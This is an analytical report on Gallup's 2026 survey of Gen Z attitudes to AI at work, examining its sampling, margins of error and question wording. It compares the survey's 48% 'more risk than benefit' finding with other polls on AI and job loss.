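# Gen Z's fears about AI, jobs and careers in the 2026 Gallup survey

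## Who Gallup surveyed and what it asked

Generative AI, which creates content such as text or images on instruction, reached a mass public in November 2022 with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Americans who were then at school or starting work have since had to study and look for jobs alongside it. Most of them belong to Generation Z, or Gen Z, which the American polling company Gallup defines as people born from 1997 to 2012. In February and March 2026, Gallup asked 1,572 Gen Z Americans what they think of AI. Among those with jobs, 48% said that its risks in the workforce outweigh its benefits. Press coverage took the results as a sign that young people fear for their jobs and careers. Whether the survey supports that reading depends on whom Gallup questioned and exactly what it asked.

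The results came out on 9 April 2026 in Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) and a Walton Family Foundation press release, *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026). They are part of Voices of Gen Z, a series that Gallup and the foundation have run since 2023. The foundation and GSV Ventures commissioned the AI survey. The foundation is the philanthropy of the descendants of Sam and Helen Walton, the family behind Walmart, and education is one of its main fields. GSV Ventures invests in education technology and has backed companies such as Coursera, ClassDojo and MasterClass.

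Both sponsors therefore have a stake in how schools take up AI. The results reflect poorly on the technology, so it is hard to argue that the sponsors skewed the answers in its favor. Their interests are easier to see in the choice of subjects. Of the sixteen charts in *The AI Paradox*, six present answers from school students alone and two present answers from workers. The foundation also supports some of the outlets that covered the survey. The 74, a nonprofit news site on education, discloses this support in *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), and The Up and Up, a newsletter about Gen Z, does so in *ai anxiety core*.

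### How Gallup found its respondents

Gallup drew the sample from the Gallup Panel, a standing pool of adults who have agreed to answer surveys from time to time. Gallup puts the membership at about 100,000. It is a probability panel: Gallup picks households at random, from address lists or by dialling random telephone numbers, and people can join only if invited. Members of opt-in panels often volunteer through advertisements or customer lists, so nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in the pool. According to Gallup's guidance on opt-in samples, the usual calculations of sampling error then have no basis.

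Gallup invites people at random, but those who take part are not a random sample of those invited. Gallup (2022) put its typical recruitment rate at about 10%, and its typical response rate at about 40% for a fifteen-minute survey of adults that stays open for a week. At those rates, about four of every hundred people invited into the panel would answer such a survey, and fewer after accounting for people who leave the panel. People under 30 leave at a higher rate than average. Gallup pays most participants a few dollars to keep them, and it corrects the remaining imbalance by weighting. For example, if men without a degree make up a smaller share of respondents than of the population, each of their answers counts for more.

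Weighting can correct the sample's mix of ages, sexes, education levels, ethnic groups and regions. It does much less to correct for differences in outlook between people who answer surveys and people of the same age and schooling who don't. The 2026 survey also ran only on the web, so it left out panel members without internet access, whom Gallup can reach by post or telephone. Gallup warns in its notes on the panel that leaving these people out matters most when the topic is related to internet use, as AI plainly is. This group is probably small at the ages surveyed.

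Gallup stopped keeping children in the panel around 2012, so it reached teenagers through adult members who had a child of 18 or younger at home. This gave it 695 respondents aged 14 to 18. The other 877, aged 18 to 29, were panel members themselves. Teenagers could therefore take part only if a parent had joined the panel and was willing to pass the survey on.

Walsh (2026), in *Frustration, Skepticism*, an article and interview for the newspaper Education Week, put teenagers at about 44% of the sample. Of all respondents, 656 were still in school, in twelfth grade or below, and 916 had left. The second group outnumbers the panel members by 39, so it must include at least 39 of the teenagers Gallup found through their parents. Much of any result for "Gen Z" as a whole therefore comes from people who have not begun a career, so Gallup reports its two questions about AI in the workplace only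 for respondents with jobs. The 74 blurred this when it described the 48% figure as nearly half of "respondents" rather than of those with jobs.

### How precise the figures are

A margin of sampling error is the range around a survey figure within which the true figure would fall 95% of the time if only chance in sampling mattered. In a simple random sample everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally. The margin for a figure near 50% is then

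1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n),

where n is the number of respondents. For 1,572 people this comes to about 2.5 percentage points.

Gallup reports a margin of error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.5 for a simple random sample of the same size. The margin is larger because Gallup weighted the responses, and when some answers count for more than others, the result varies more with who happened to respond. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of the results compared with a simple random sample. Because the margin grows with the square root of the variance, the design effect is the square of the ratio between the two margins, (3.6 ÷ 2.5)², or about 2.1. For a question put to everyone, the 1,572 respondents therefore supply about as much information as a simple random sample of 750.

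That is a substantial loss, but not an alarming one. ABC News' *Sampling Error* cites a design effect of 2.25 for American exit polls, whose interviews are clustered as well as weighted. Gallup includes the design effect in its margin of error, but Langer Research, a polling firm, notes that many published polls leave it out and so understate their margins.

The margin of error is 4.6 points for the 916 people no longer in school and 5.4 points for the 656 still in school. Smaller groups have larger margins. Employed respondents matter most for job fears, but Gallup has not published how many there were. If they all came from the 916, as Gallup's phrase "young adults in the workforce" suggests, their margin must be above 4.6 points. For example, a group of 600 with a design effect of 2 would have a margin of about 5.7 points.

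None of these margins covers errors of other kinds, such as a question that people understand in different ways.

### The survey of March 2025

Most of the attention in April 2026 went to changes since the previous year, so the earlier survey matters nearly as much as the new one. Gallup published the earlier survey as *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*. It had the same sponsors, used the same panel and also reached teenagers through their parents.

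| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 6–13 March | 24 February–4 March |
| Ages | 13–28 | 14–29 |
| All respondents | 3,465 | 1,572 |
| Teenagers found through parents | 1,460 | 695 |
| Adult panel members | 2,005 | 877 |
| Margin, all respondents | ±2.4 points | ±3.6 points |
| Margin, those no longer in school | ±3.3 points | ±4.6 points |
| Design effect implied by the overall margin | 2.1 | 2.1 |

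The design effect is the same in both years. The 2026 figures are less precise because Gallup surveyed fewer than half as many people.

The age range moved up by a year because Gallup defines Gen Z by birth year, 1997 to 2012, rather than by age. Part of any change between the surveys may therefore come from the generation getting older. Someone who was a student in March 2025 could have a first job a year later and would then answer the workplace questions for the first time.

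The margin of error is larger for a comparison of two surveys than for either one alone, as Pew Research Center notes about election polls. For two independent samples, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, which for all respondents is √(3.6² + 2.4²), or about 4.3 points. In 2026, 51% of respondents used generative AI at least weekly, up from 47% in 2025. This four-point rise is just within the combined margin, and Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) accordingly treats use as unchanged.

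### The questions about work

Five items in *The AI Paradox* touch on work or careers. The headlines came from the risk-benefit question, which Gallup asked employed respondents: "Which of the following comes closest to your opinion about artificial intelligence?" They could answer that the potential benefits of AI in the workforce outweigh the risks, that the two are about equal, or that the risks outweigh the benefits. The wording Gallup printed for 2025 is slightly different, with "in the workplace" in the question and no mention of the workforce in the answers.

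Gallup also asked employed respondents which work they would trust most. Work completed without AI was chosen by 69%, while 28% chose work done with AI's help and 3% chose work done by AI alone. This question is about the quality of what AI produces, and workers could give any of the three answers while feeling secure in their jobs.

Gallup asked all respondents, including the school students, whether AI tools can help them complete work faster. In 2026, 56% agreed, down ten points from the year before. A fifteen-year-old would presumably take "work" to mean homework, so the figure is weak evidence about employment.

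Gallup asked two questions about future careers, and put both to school students only. Of these students, 48% agreed that they will need to know how to use AI in their future jobs, which Gallup considers similar to the previous year's 45%. Among the 59% of students who had talked with their parents about AI, 57% said they had discussed AI's importance for future careers.

Gallup did not ask in any of these questions whether AI will take the respondent's job. The published results also include no question on whether AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country or whether it makes a first job harder to get.

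The idea of job loss came from commentary on the survey's figures. In one sentence, *The AI Paradox* describes AI as a potential disruptor of entry-level roles, meaning jobs open to people with little or no experience, but as background about the labour market. The headline of the Walton Family Foundation's press release ends with "Workplace Fears Mount". The foundation's summary for educators, *Guiding Gen Z Through The Age of AI* (2026), follows the risk-benefit result with the remark that young workers are starting to question what AI "might replace or disrupt", which no published answer shows. Zach Hrynowski, a lead author of the Gallup report, suggested to The 74 that students see AI taking their future jobs, an explanation he called one of his "working theories".

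Gallup asked more questions than it printed results for in *The AI Paradox*. The press release includes results on cheating by classmates and on whether people would rather have a human or an AI as a tutor or financial adviser. The foundation's summary adds that 78% want AI allowed in the classroom. Some of the missing results concern work. According to The Up and Up, men and college-educated employees are the most likely to use AI on the job. Hrynowski told Walsh that workplaces had become more likely to set policies on its use. Gallup had published results on both subjects in 2025, when 30% of Gen Z adults used AI for their work at least monthly and 55% of workers said their employer had no rules about it.

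The full questionnaire for the 2026 survey does not appear to be public. Gallup's download page, *Walton Family Foundation Gen Z Research*, offers reports. For the 2023 study in the same series, the Walton Family Foundation also linked to crosstabs, the tables that break answers down by group, but there seem to be none for the AI survey. Gallup may therefore have asked about job loss and left the answers out. That would be odd, because the sponsors put workplace fears in their headline and a direct question about job loss would have been their best evidence.

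## What the finding that 48% see more risk than benefit means

Gallup published no question about losing a job, so the claim that young workers fear losing theirs relies heavily on the risk-benefit question. Employed Gen Zers answered that question much more negatively in 2026 than a year earlier.

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI in the workforce outweigh potential benefits | 37% | 48% | +11 |
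| Potential benefits and risks are about equal | 43% | 37% | −6 |
| Potential benefits outweigh the risks | 20% | 15% | −5 |

The 43% is what remains after subtracting the other two answers for 2025, so rounding could put it off by a point.

Workers who saw more risk outnumbered those who saw more benefit by a little under two to one in 2025 and by more than three to one in 2026. Even so, 52% of workers in 2026 did not say the risks outweighed the benefits.

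The question measures whether people think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, not how much they fear it. Someone who expects AI to eliminate their occupation but make other workers far more productive might answer "about equal", while someone with mild worries who sees no benefit would answer that the risks are greater. The share of workers who fear for their jobs could therefore be higher or lower than 48%.

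### Whether the rise could be chance

Without a published margin for workers alone, the nearest margins are those for everyone no longer in school, 4.6 points in 2026 and 3.3 points in 2025. Dividing a margin by 1.96 gives the standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance in sampling moves a survey figure away from the true one. The two standard errors are about 2.35 and 1.68 points, and the standard error of the difference between the years is

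√(2.35² + 1.68²) ≈ 2.9 points.

The 11-point rise is 3.8 times the standard error of the difference between the two surveys. If opinion had not changed, two surveys this precise would differ by at least that much only about once in 7,000 tries.

This calculation is too generous because some people who had left school had no job and did not count toward the result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) table *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population by age, sex, and race* (2025) shows that 35.3 million of the 52.2 million Americans aged 18 to 29, or 68%, were working in March 2025. The rate seems to have been stable since. BLS (2026) reports that 67.5% of people aged 20 to 24 were working in July 2026, compared with 67.6% a year earlier.

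If 68% of the respondents who had left school had jobs in each survey, there were about 620 workers in 2026 and 1,360 in 2025, though Gallup's true counts may differ. A second assumption is that weighting reduced precision by the same factor for workers as for everyone else.

| | Everyone out of school | Workers only (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents, 2025 and 2026 | 2,005 and 916 | 1,360 and 620 |
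| Standard error of the 11-point rise in "more risk" | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 95% range for that rise | 5.3 to 16.7 points | 4.1 to 17.9 points |
| Standard error of the 5-point fall in "more benefit" | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 95% range for that fall | 0.8 to 9.2 points | −0.1 to 10.1 points |

The rise in "more risk" is unlikely to be due to chance on either basis. Chance could plausibly explain it only if about a quarter or fewer of the respondents out of school had jobs, which is far below the national rate. The size of the rise is much less certain, and the data are consistent with anything from about 4 to 18 points.

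The fall in "more benefit" is less certain. Its standard errors are smaller, because percentages far from 50% vary less from sample to sample, but the change is also less than half as large. With the assumed number of workers, the range for the change just includes zero. Rounding adds a little more doubt, because figures rounded to 20% and 15% could be 4 to 6 points apart.

It matters to say whose opinion the 48% is. Under the same assumption, it would represent about 300 people, or 19% of the 1,572 who took the survey, whereas The 74 implied that it was nearly half of them.

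### Whether the two years are comparable

A difference between the surveys could reflect sampling error, but Gallup also changed the wording, and its own figure for 2025 is inconsistent.

Gallup's 2025 report put the share who saw more risk than benefit at 36%, as did *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025), the Walton Family Foundation's press release for that survey. Gallup's 2026 publications give the 2025 share as 37%. The foundation's press release, issued the day the new results came out, reported an 11-point increase, but its summary for educators said "up from 36%", which makes the increase 12 points. A true figure of about 36.5% or a recalculation with new weights could explain the discrepancy, which doesn't affect whether the rise was real.

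A bigger problem is that the 2025 report is unclear about whom its figure covers. The text attributes the answers to Gen Z workers, but the note under the chart reads "Among Gen Z adults", which would include people without jobs. The figure probably covers only workers, because Gallup put the same note under a chart of how often "Gen Z employees" use AI at work.

If the label were accurate, the 2025 figure would cover all adults and the 2026 figure only workers. That difference could hardly explain the whole rise. If 48% of workers had already seen more risk than benefit in 2025, the 37% figure for all adults would mean that only about 14% of adults without jobs did. Yet 53% of adult Gen Zers said that year that AI made them anxious, according to the Walton Family Foundation.

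The change in wording is harder to dismiss. In 2025 the answer options compared "potential risks" with "potential benefits". In 2026 Gallup kept "potential" for the benefits but dropped it for the risks, which makes the risks sound more certain. It also replaced "workplace" with "workforce", which may bring jobs to mind more readily because it refers to the workers rather than the place where they use tools. To measure the effect of these changes, Gallup would have had to give each version to a random half of the same sample.

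Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on another survey, conducted with Bentley University, that asks American adults whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share answering "more harm" rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, the largest rise in any age group. This is also an 11-point rise from almost the same starting level, and the new wording of the risk-benefit question can't have caused it.

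The match between the two results makes it more likely that young workers' opinion really shifted. It also weakens the case that their fear is specific to work, because the Bentley question asks about harm in general and young adults' views worsened by the same amount. Some of the workers who told Gallup that AI is risky in the workforce may have been expressing a lower opinion of AI in general.

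### What workers could have meant by risk

Gallup did not define "risk", so people could answer that AI's risks outweigh its benefits for reasons other than fear of losing a job. A call center worker might give that answer because they expect a chatbot to replace the whole team, and a nurse might give it after finding mistakes in AI-written notes. Others might think colleagues are forgetting how to write, or object to banks using AI to judge loan applicants.

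The question also did not specify who faced the risk. Workers gave an opinion about the workforce, and people can be pessimistic about that even when they feel safe themselves. In 2025, 29% of the workers Gallup surveyed said that AI did not exist for their work. Presumably many of them were judging its effects on other people's jobs.

Gallup has linked the result to different concerns in different years. In 2025 it introduced the figure as a sign of concern about "the quality of AI-produced work", though it wrote only that for many workers the perceived risks "may relate" to quality. It put the figure in the same chart as a question about whether AI should be used only if it makes fewer mistakes than a human. In 2026 it presented the figure as an extension of worries about learning, creativity and critical thinking, writing that employed Gen Zers "echo these concerns relative to the workplace".

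The body of the 2026 press release never mentions job loss, although readers would naturally take the mounting workplace fears in its headline to mean fear of losing work. The harm it describes is that relying on AI may make learning harder, which 80% of all respondents thought likely. Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, says in the release that the generation is concerned about "learning, trust and career readiness". Career readiness relates to employment, but people can feel unprepared for a career without expecting to lose it to AI.

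*Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank the Brookings Institution, cites the 48% under the heading "Job displacement", as evidence that fears of labor market upheaval are common among Gen Z. It covers weakened thinking, damaged relationships and environmental harm under separate headings. But the 48% could just as well reflect concern about at least one of these, weakened thinking.

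There is good evidence that young adults worry about lost skills. In the Fortune article *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy*, Rogelberg (2026) reports on a survey of nearly 2,500 Americans aged 18 to 28, which researchers at the Wharton business school conducted with Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation in October 2025. Of those surveyed, 79% believed that AI makes people lazier and 62% were concerned that it makes people less smart. Rogelberg reports that far fewer of Gen Z, nearly one-fifth, worry about AI displacing them at work.

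These numbers don't rank the fears exactly, because it is easier to agree that AI makes people lazy than to admit to worrying about one's own future. Benjamin Lira Luttges, who led the Wharton research, told Rogelberg that respondents may think the damage happens only to others. Still, beliefs about lost skills are common enough that they could explain why many of the 48% see more risk than benefit, even if those respondents don't fear unemployment.

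Distrust of employers is another possible explanation. Gallup reports that in the Bentley survey, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. Irresponsible use could mean replacing staff, but it could equally mean monitoring them or mistreating customers.

### Trust in work done with AI

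If workers were thinking mainly of poor output when they judged AI's risks, their trust in its work should have fallen as their sense of risk grew. Gallup asked employed Gen Zers which of three kinds of work they would trust most.

| Work trusted more | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without AI | 64% | 69% |
| Completed by someone with the use of AI | 33% | 28% |
| Completed using only AI | 3% | 3% |

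The preference for work done without AI is strong, as it was in 2025. The five-point rise could be due to chance. With the assumed numbers of workers, its standard error is about 3.3 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11. Gallup accordingly calls the results similar to the previous year's.

Some coverage was less careful. In *Gen Z Workers Pick Human-Only Output Over AI-Assisted*, an article for the trade publication Search Engine Journal, Southern reported that the gap between the top two answers was widening. Southern's figures for 2025 are 65% and 32%, each one point off those in Gallup's 2025 report. The 2025 risk figure also differs by a point between publications, so Gallup may have recalculated that year's data. With Southern's numbers, the shift is only four points each way, which makes the widening even less certain. Gizmodo's *Gen Z's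 Use of AI Is Plateauing* presented the 2026 results as the views of respondents in general, though they come only from workers.

Southern rightly points out that workers had to choose one kind of work, so their answers show a preference but are weak evidence of how far anyone trusts AI. A person could find AI-assisted work acceptable and still choose work done without it.

Doubts about quality may therefore explain much of the level of concern, as Gallup suggested in 2025. They explain the increase in concern less well, because the preference for human work changed less than half as much as the view of risk. The samples are too small to confirm this difference, since a rise in distrust as large as the rise in perceived risk would still be just inside the 95% range.

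### Weaker belief in AI's benefits

Workers can come to see more risk than benefit in AI because the benefits look smaller to them, even if they are no more afraid than before. Answers to the questions Gallup asked all Gen Z respondents suggest that this happened between 2025 and 2026.

| Opinion, all Gen Z | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools can help complete work faster | 66% | 56% |
| AI tools can help people learn faster | 53% | 46% |
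| AI will help with finding accurate information | 43% | 37% |
| AI will hurt with finding accurate information | 38% | 39% |
| AI will help with coming up with new ideas | 42% | 31% |
| AI will hurt with coming up with new ideas | 36% | 38% |
| AI will help with thinking carefully | 22% | 25% |
| AI will hurt with thinking carefully | 49% | 42% |

The belief that AI speeds up work fell by ten points, well outside the combined margin of error of 4.3 points for the full samples. Belief in three other benefits fell by 6 to 11 points. Over the same year, the share expecting harm barely changed for information and new ideas, and fell by seven points for careful thinking. Gallup describes concern about critical thinking as not significantly different from 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the published margins, but the concern did not grow under either reading.

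So young people came to expect less benefit from AI, while their expectations of harm to their own abilities stayed level or eased. If workers followed the same pattern, some would have moved from "about equal" to "more risk" without becoming more afraid. The answers are only indirect evidence about workers, because the sample includes school students. They also don't cover job loss, so fear of that could have grown too.

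Young workers can consider AI slow and unreliable and still fear losing their jobs to it, because their employers decide whether to replace them and may think better of the technology or care more about its price. Finding out how many have this fear would require asking them directly.

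## What young people say when asked directly about losing jobs to AI

Several pollsters have asked Americans about AI and jobs more directly than Gallup did in the risk-benefit question that produced the 48% figure. The share who sound afraid ranges from under 5% to over 80%, depending on the question. Much of that variation exists because "fear of losing jobs to AI" can refer to three different beliefs.

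Fear of losing one's own job is a worker's belief or worry that technology will eliminate their current job. The expectation of fewer jobs is the belief that AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country, whatever happens to one's own. Fear of not being hired is the worry that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs.

A translation student who has never worked has no job to lose, and she may think that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys, perhaps in care homes and construction. She can still worry that she won't be hired because translation agencies have stopped taking on beginners.

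A 28-year-old firefighter with a permanent post, by contrast, may expect AI to eliminate millions of office jobs while feeling sure of his own, and he isn't looking for another. An emergency dispatcher whose city plans to hand dispatching to software could fear losing his job and still believe that the country will have plenty of work and that the next city would hire him.

A pollster who asked only workers about their current jobs would leave out the student. If the question were only about the number of jobs in the country, the firefighter would count as a pessimist and the student might count as an optimist.

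### The number of jobs in the country

Most young adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults of all ages from 22 to 28 June 2026. It asked whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years, and people could also answer "not sure". *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) compares the share who answered "fewer jobs" with the share in August 2024.

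| Age | 2024 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 |
| All adults | 64% | 71% | +7 |

In 2024, adults under 30 were less likely than people between 30 and 64 to expect job losses from AI. By 2026, the two groups were equally likely to expect them, so young adults' pessimism on this question is typical of working-age Americans.

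The 2026 Bentley University survey had very similar results. Gallup reports that 75% of adults aged 18 to 29 expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 62% in 2025. The share expecting AI to increase jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Two pollsters with different samples found rises of 12 and 13 points from almost the same starting level, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. Young adults were still slightly less pessimistic than adults as a whole (79%) and clearly less pessimistic than people aged 45 to 59 (84%).

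Pew also asked how people feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Concern among older people rose mostly in the two years to 2023 and has since stayed about level or fallen, while concern among adults under 30 has kept rising. Over the five years, the share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%.

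The 2021 figures are not perfectly comparable with the rest. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), that year's question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began by explaining what they do. The new wording can't account for the rise among young adults, though, because their figure was 29% in December 2022, after Pew had dropped the explanation. The group also changed between 2021 and 2026, as everyone who had been 25 or older in 2021 left it and people who had been teenagers joined.

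Concern about AI in daily life covers much more than work, so these figures are only background to the job question. Even expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs is weak evidence that someone fears losing their own. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 83% of American adults expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Yet half of workers are extremely or very confident that they can adapt their skills to changing demands in their current jobs. If workers expect net job losses as often as other adults do, at least 33% of them both expect those losses and feel confident that they can adapt.

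Workers were less sure about their longer-term prospects, and only 40% were highly confident of controlling their career path. Someone can expect to keep up with a changing job and still doubt that it will advance their career, and this doubt presumably matters more to people who are just starting out.

### Their own jobs

Far fewer people fear losing the job they have. Each August, Gallup asks workers whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete in the near future. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% had this worry in August 2026, up seven points in a year. That is the highest share since Gallup first asked in 2017, when it was 13%.

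The question is about technology in general, so it would also include workers worried about other kinds of automation. But earlier results suggest that generative AI has a lot to do with the increase. Between 2017 and 2021 the share of workers who were worried stayed between 13% and 17%. In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, it reached 22%, and Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* attributed nearly all of the increase since 2021 to college graduates. The share of graduates who were worried had risen from 8% to 20%, while the share among other workers had stayed at about 24%. By 2026 graduates were, if anything, the more worried group, at 29% compared with 25%, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026). Graduates do much of the country's writing, analysis and programming,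 which AI models can now do and earlier machines could not.

Younger workers worry more than older ones. Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026) gives the 2026 figures as 34% for those aged 18 to 44 and 19% for those aged 45 and over. Astro Awani reports that the younger group's share rose eight points from 2025 and 24 points from 2017. So the share was about 10% in 2017, slightly below the figure for all workers, which means younger workers have gone from worrying a little less than older workers to worrying much more.

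Gallup interviewed about 1,200 adults for this poll, and not all of them had jobs. Suppose that 600 did, half of them were under 45, and weighting doubled the variance, as it did in Gallup's Gen Z surveys. The margin of error for the 15-point gap between the age groups would then be about 10 points, so the gap is very probably real. If the 2025 sample was the same size, the margin for the eight-point rise among younger workers would also be about 10 points, so that rise could be due to chance. The seven-point rise among all workers would be about equal to its margin of error.

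The younger group extends to age 44, which is a more serious limitation for judging Gen Z. Gen Z's oldest members were 29, so most of the ages in the group belong to the previous generation.

*Replaced by a Machine?*, from America's New Majority Project, reports that Gallup's 2023 poll found this worry among 28% of workers aged 18 to 34, 23% of those aged 35 to 54 and 13% of those aged 55 and over. Both groups under 55 had been at 17% in 2021, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Worry had therefore grown faster among the youngest workers, but the clearest division was between workers aged 55 and over and everyone younger. The five-point gap between the two younger groups is too small to be reliable in a poll of this size.

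Gallup asks about the same fear differently in its much larger workforce surveys, where employees say how likely it is that new technology, automation, robots or AI will eliminate their job within five years. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that 18% of 23,717 employees thought this very or somewhat likely in February 2026. The share was 23% in organisations that had adopted AI. Sanders (2026), writing for the Associated Press, puts the 2025 figure for all employees at 15%.

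Most of the 18% chose "somewhat likely". Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that only about 3% to 4% of workers have called losing their job "very likely" in most of the surveys since 2023. Half of employees chose "not at all likely" in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Makridis found that workers who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who use it a few times a month or year, so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't fully explain the fear. Workers also fear job loss more in occupations where AI can do a larger share of the tasks. The higher rate among frequent users doesn't prove that using AI causes the fear, because they tend to have jobs where AI can do more of the tasks.

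Neither Kemp nor Makridis discusses how the answers vary with age. The most comparable figure for young people comes from the Wharton survey of October 2025. Rogelberg reported that nearly one-fifth of Gen Z in that survey worried about AI displacing them at work. That is close to the 18% for employees of all ages, though the two questions differ. This evidence suggests that a substantial minority of young people, perhaps between a fifth and a third, fear for their own jobs, which is well below the 48% who see more risk than benefit.

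### Getting hired

The worry is much more common when pollsters ask young people about their prospects. The Harvard Youth Poll surveyed 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 in early November 2025. In it, 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, according to Axios' *Gen Z loses faith in America*. Majorities of both parties' supporters agreed.

In Harvard's poll, 59% saw AI as a threat, compared with 48% for companies sending jobs abroad and 31% for immigration. The 59% would mean little alone, because it is easy to call something a threat when a pollster suggests it. But that tendency would have raised all three figures. AI's 11-point lead over outsourcing, a theme of American politics for decades, suggests that many respondents were worried about AI in particular.

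"Job prospects" is a broad phrase, so the 59% probably combines fear of not being hired with fear of losing a current job and worries about promotion and pay. It is still the best available figure for the fear of not being hired, because the poll included students and people out of work. Harvard surveyed nobody over 29, so the poll doesn't show whether older people were less worried.

A Gallup poll about the local job market does allow a comparison by age. In the summer of 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans whether it was a good time to find a job where they lived. *Young Americans are more pessimistic about jobs than their parents* (Riccardi, 2026) reports that 43% of those aged 15 to 34 said it was, compared with 64% of those aged 55 and over. The margin of error for the whole sample was 4.4 points. Even if each age group had only 300 people, the margin of error for the 21-point difference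 between them would be about 11 points.

This question does not mention AI. People could call it a bad time to find a job because of high interest rates, tariffs or a factory closing nearby, so the result shows how young people see the job market but does not by itself show what they blame.

There is some reason to suspect that AI plays a part. The share of younger Americans calling it a good time to find a job fell by 27 points between 2023 and 2025, as generative AI was spreading through offices. Gallup also found the most pessimism among college graduates, young people who had not yet secured a first job, and young women. Someone who feared that AI was closing entry-level openings would probably be in one of the first two groups.

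The international results make AI a less convincing explanation. Gallup asked the same question in 141 countries for its World Poll, and the gap between young and old was widest in the United States. The median across countries was 48% for younger people and 38% for older people, the reverse of the American pattern. Young people in Canada and New Zealand were also gloomy, but so were older people there. People can use the same chatbots in most of these countries, so if AI were the main cause, similar gaps should have appeared elsewhere. American employers may have moved faster than others to replace junior staff with AI, but the cause could equally be something particular to the American economy or its politics.

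Riccardi points out that older Americans, who are more optimistic about the job market, are also more likely to be retired. They may be thinking of the low unemployment rate, while a 22-year-old looking for work is thinking of unanswered applications. Comparing only job seekers across age groups would be fairer.

Some press coverage has treated low enthusiasm for AI as fear about jobs. In August 2026 the employment website Glassdoor found that only a third of Gen Z workers spoke positively about AI's impact on the workplace, compared with 47% of Generation X (born 1965 to 1980). CBS News reported this under the headline *Younger workers are more scared of AI than older employees, survey finds*. Glassdoor had measured opinions of AI, and its economist Chris Martin made the link to jobs, saying he suspected that young workers feared for their prospects. The Harvard result makes his suspicion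 reasonable, but the Glassdoor figures do not test it.

### Why the percentages are so far apart

The main questions differ in who answered them and how far ahead people had to look, as well as in what they were about.

| Question | Who answered | Period | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI lead to fewer US jobs? (Pew, 2026) | All adults | 20 years | 73% (18–29) | 74% (30–49), 72% (50–64), 63% (65+) |
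| Will AI reduce the number of US jobs? (Bentley-Gallup, 2026) | All adults | 10 years | 75% (18–29) | 84% (45–59) |
| Is AI a threat to your job prospects? (Harvard, 2025) | Adults under 30 | Not reported | 59% (18–29) | Not surveyed |
| Do you worry that technology will make your job obsolete? (Gallup, 2026) | Workers | Near future | 34% (18–44) | 19% (45+) |
| Is technology likely to eliminate your job? (Gallup, 2026) | Employees | 5 years | 18% for all ages | 18% for all ages |
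| Is it a good time to find a job locally? (Gallup, 2025) | People aged 15 and over | Now | 43% say yes (15–34) | 64% say yes (55+) |

Whose job the question is about matters most. People who think AI will eliminate one job in ten should expect fewer jobs in the country, but most of them can reasonably expect to keep their own. So it is consistent for 71% of adults to foresee fewer jobs while 18% of employees think they will probably lose theirs.

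Two polls by Reuters and the research firm Ipsos fit this pattern. In August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. In June 2026, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Allwork.Space's *Half Of Americans Fear AI Could Cost Their Household A Job* (2026).

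The household figure is about twice Gallup's 27% for workers' own jobs, but the two may reflect much the same level of fear. Suppose that people worry about any given job with a probability of 27%, and that they judge each job in their household separately. In a household with two workers, the chance of worrying about at least one job is

1 − (1 − 0.27)² ≈ 47%,

and with three workers it is 61%. In practice the worries within a household tend to go together, which lowers these figures, and many households have one worker or none. Still, adding other people's jobs to the question can raise the result a great deal. It matters especially for young adults who live with their parents, since they may be worrying about a parent's job.

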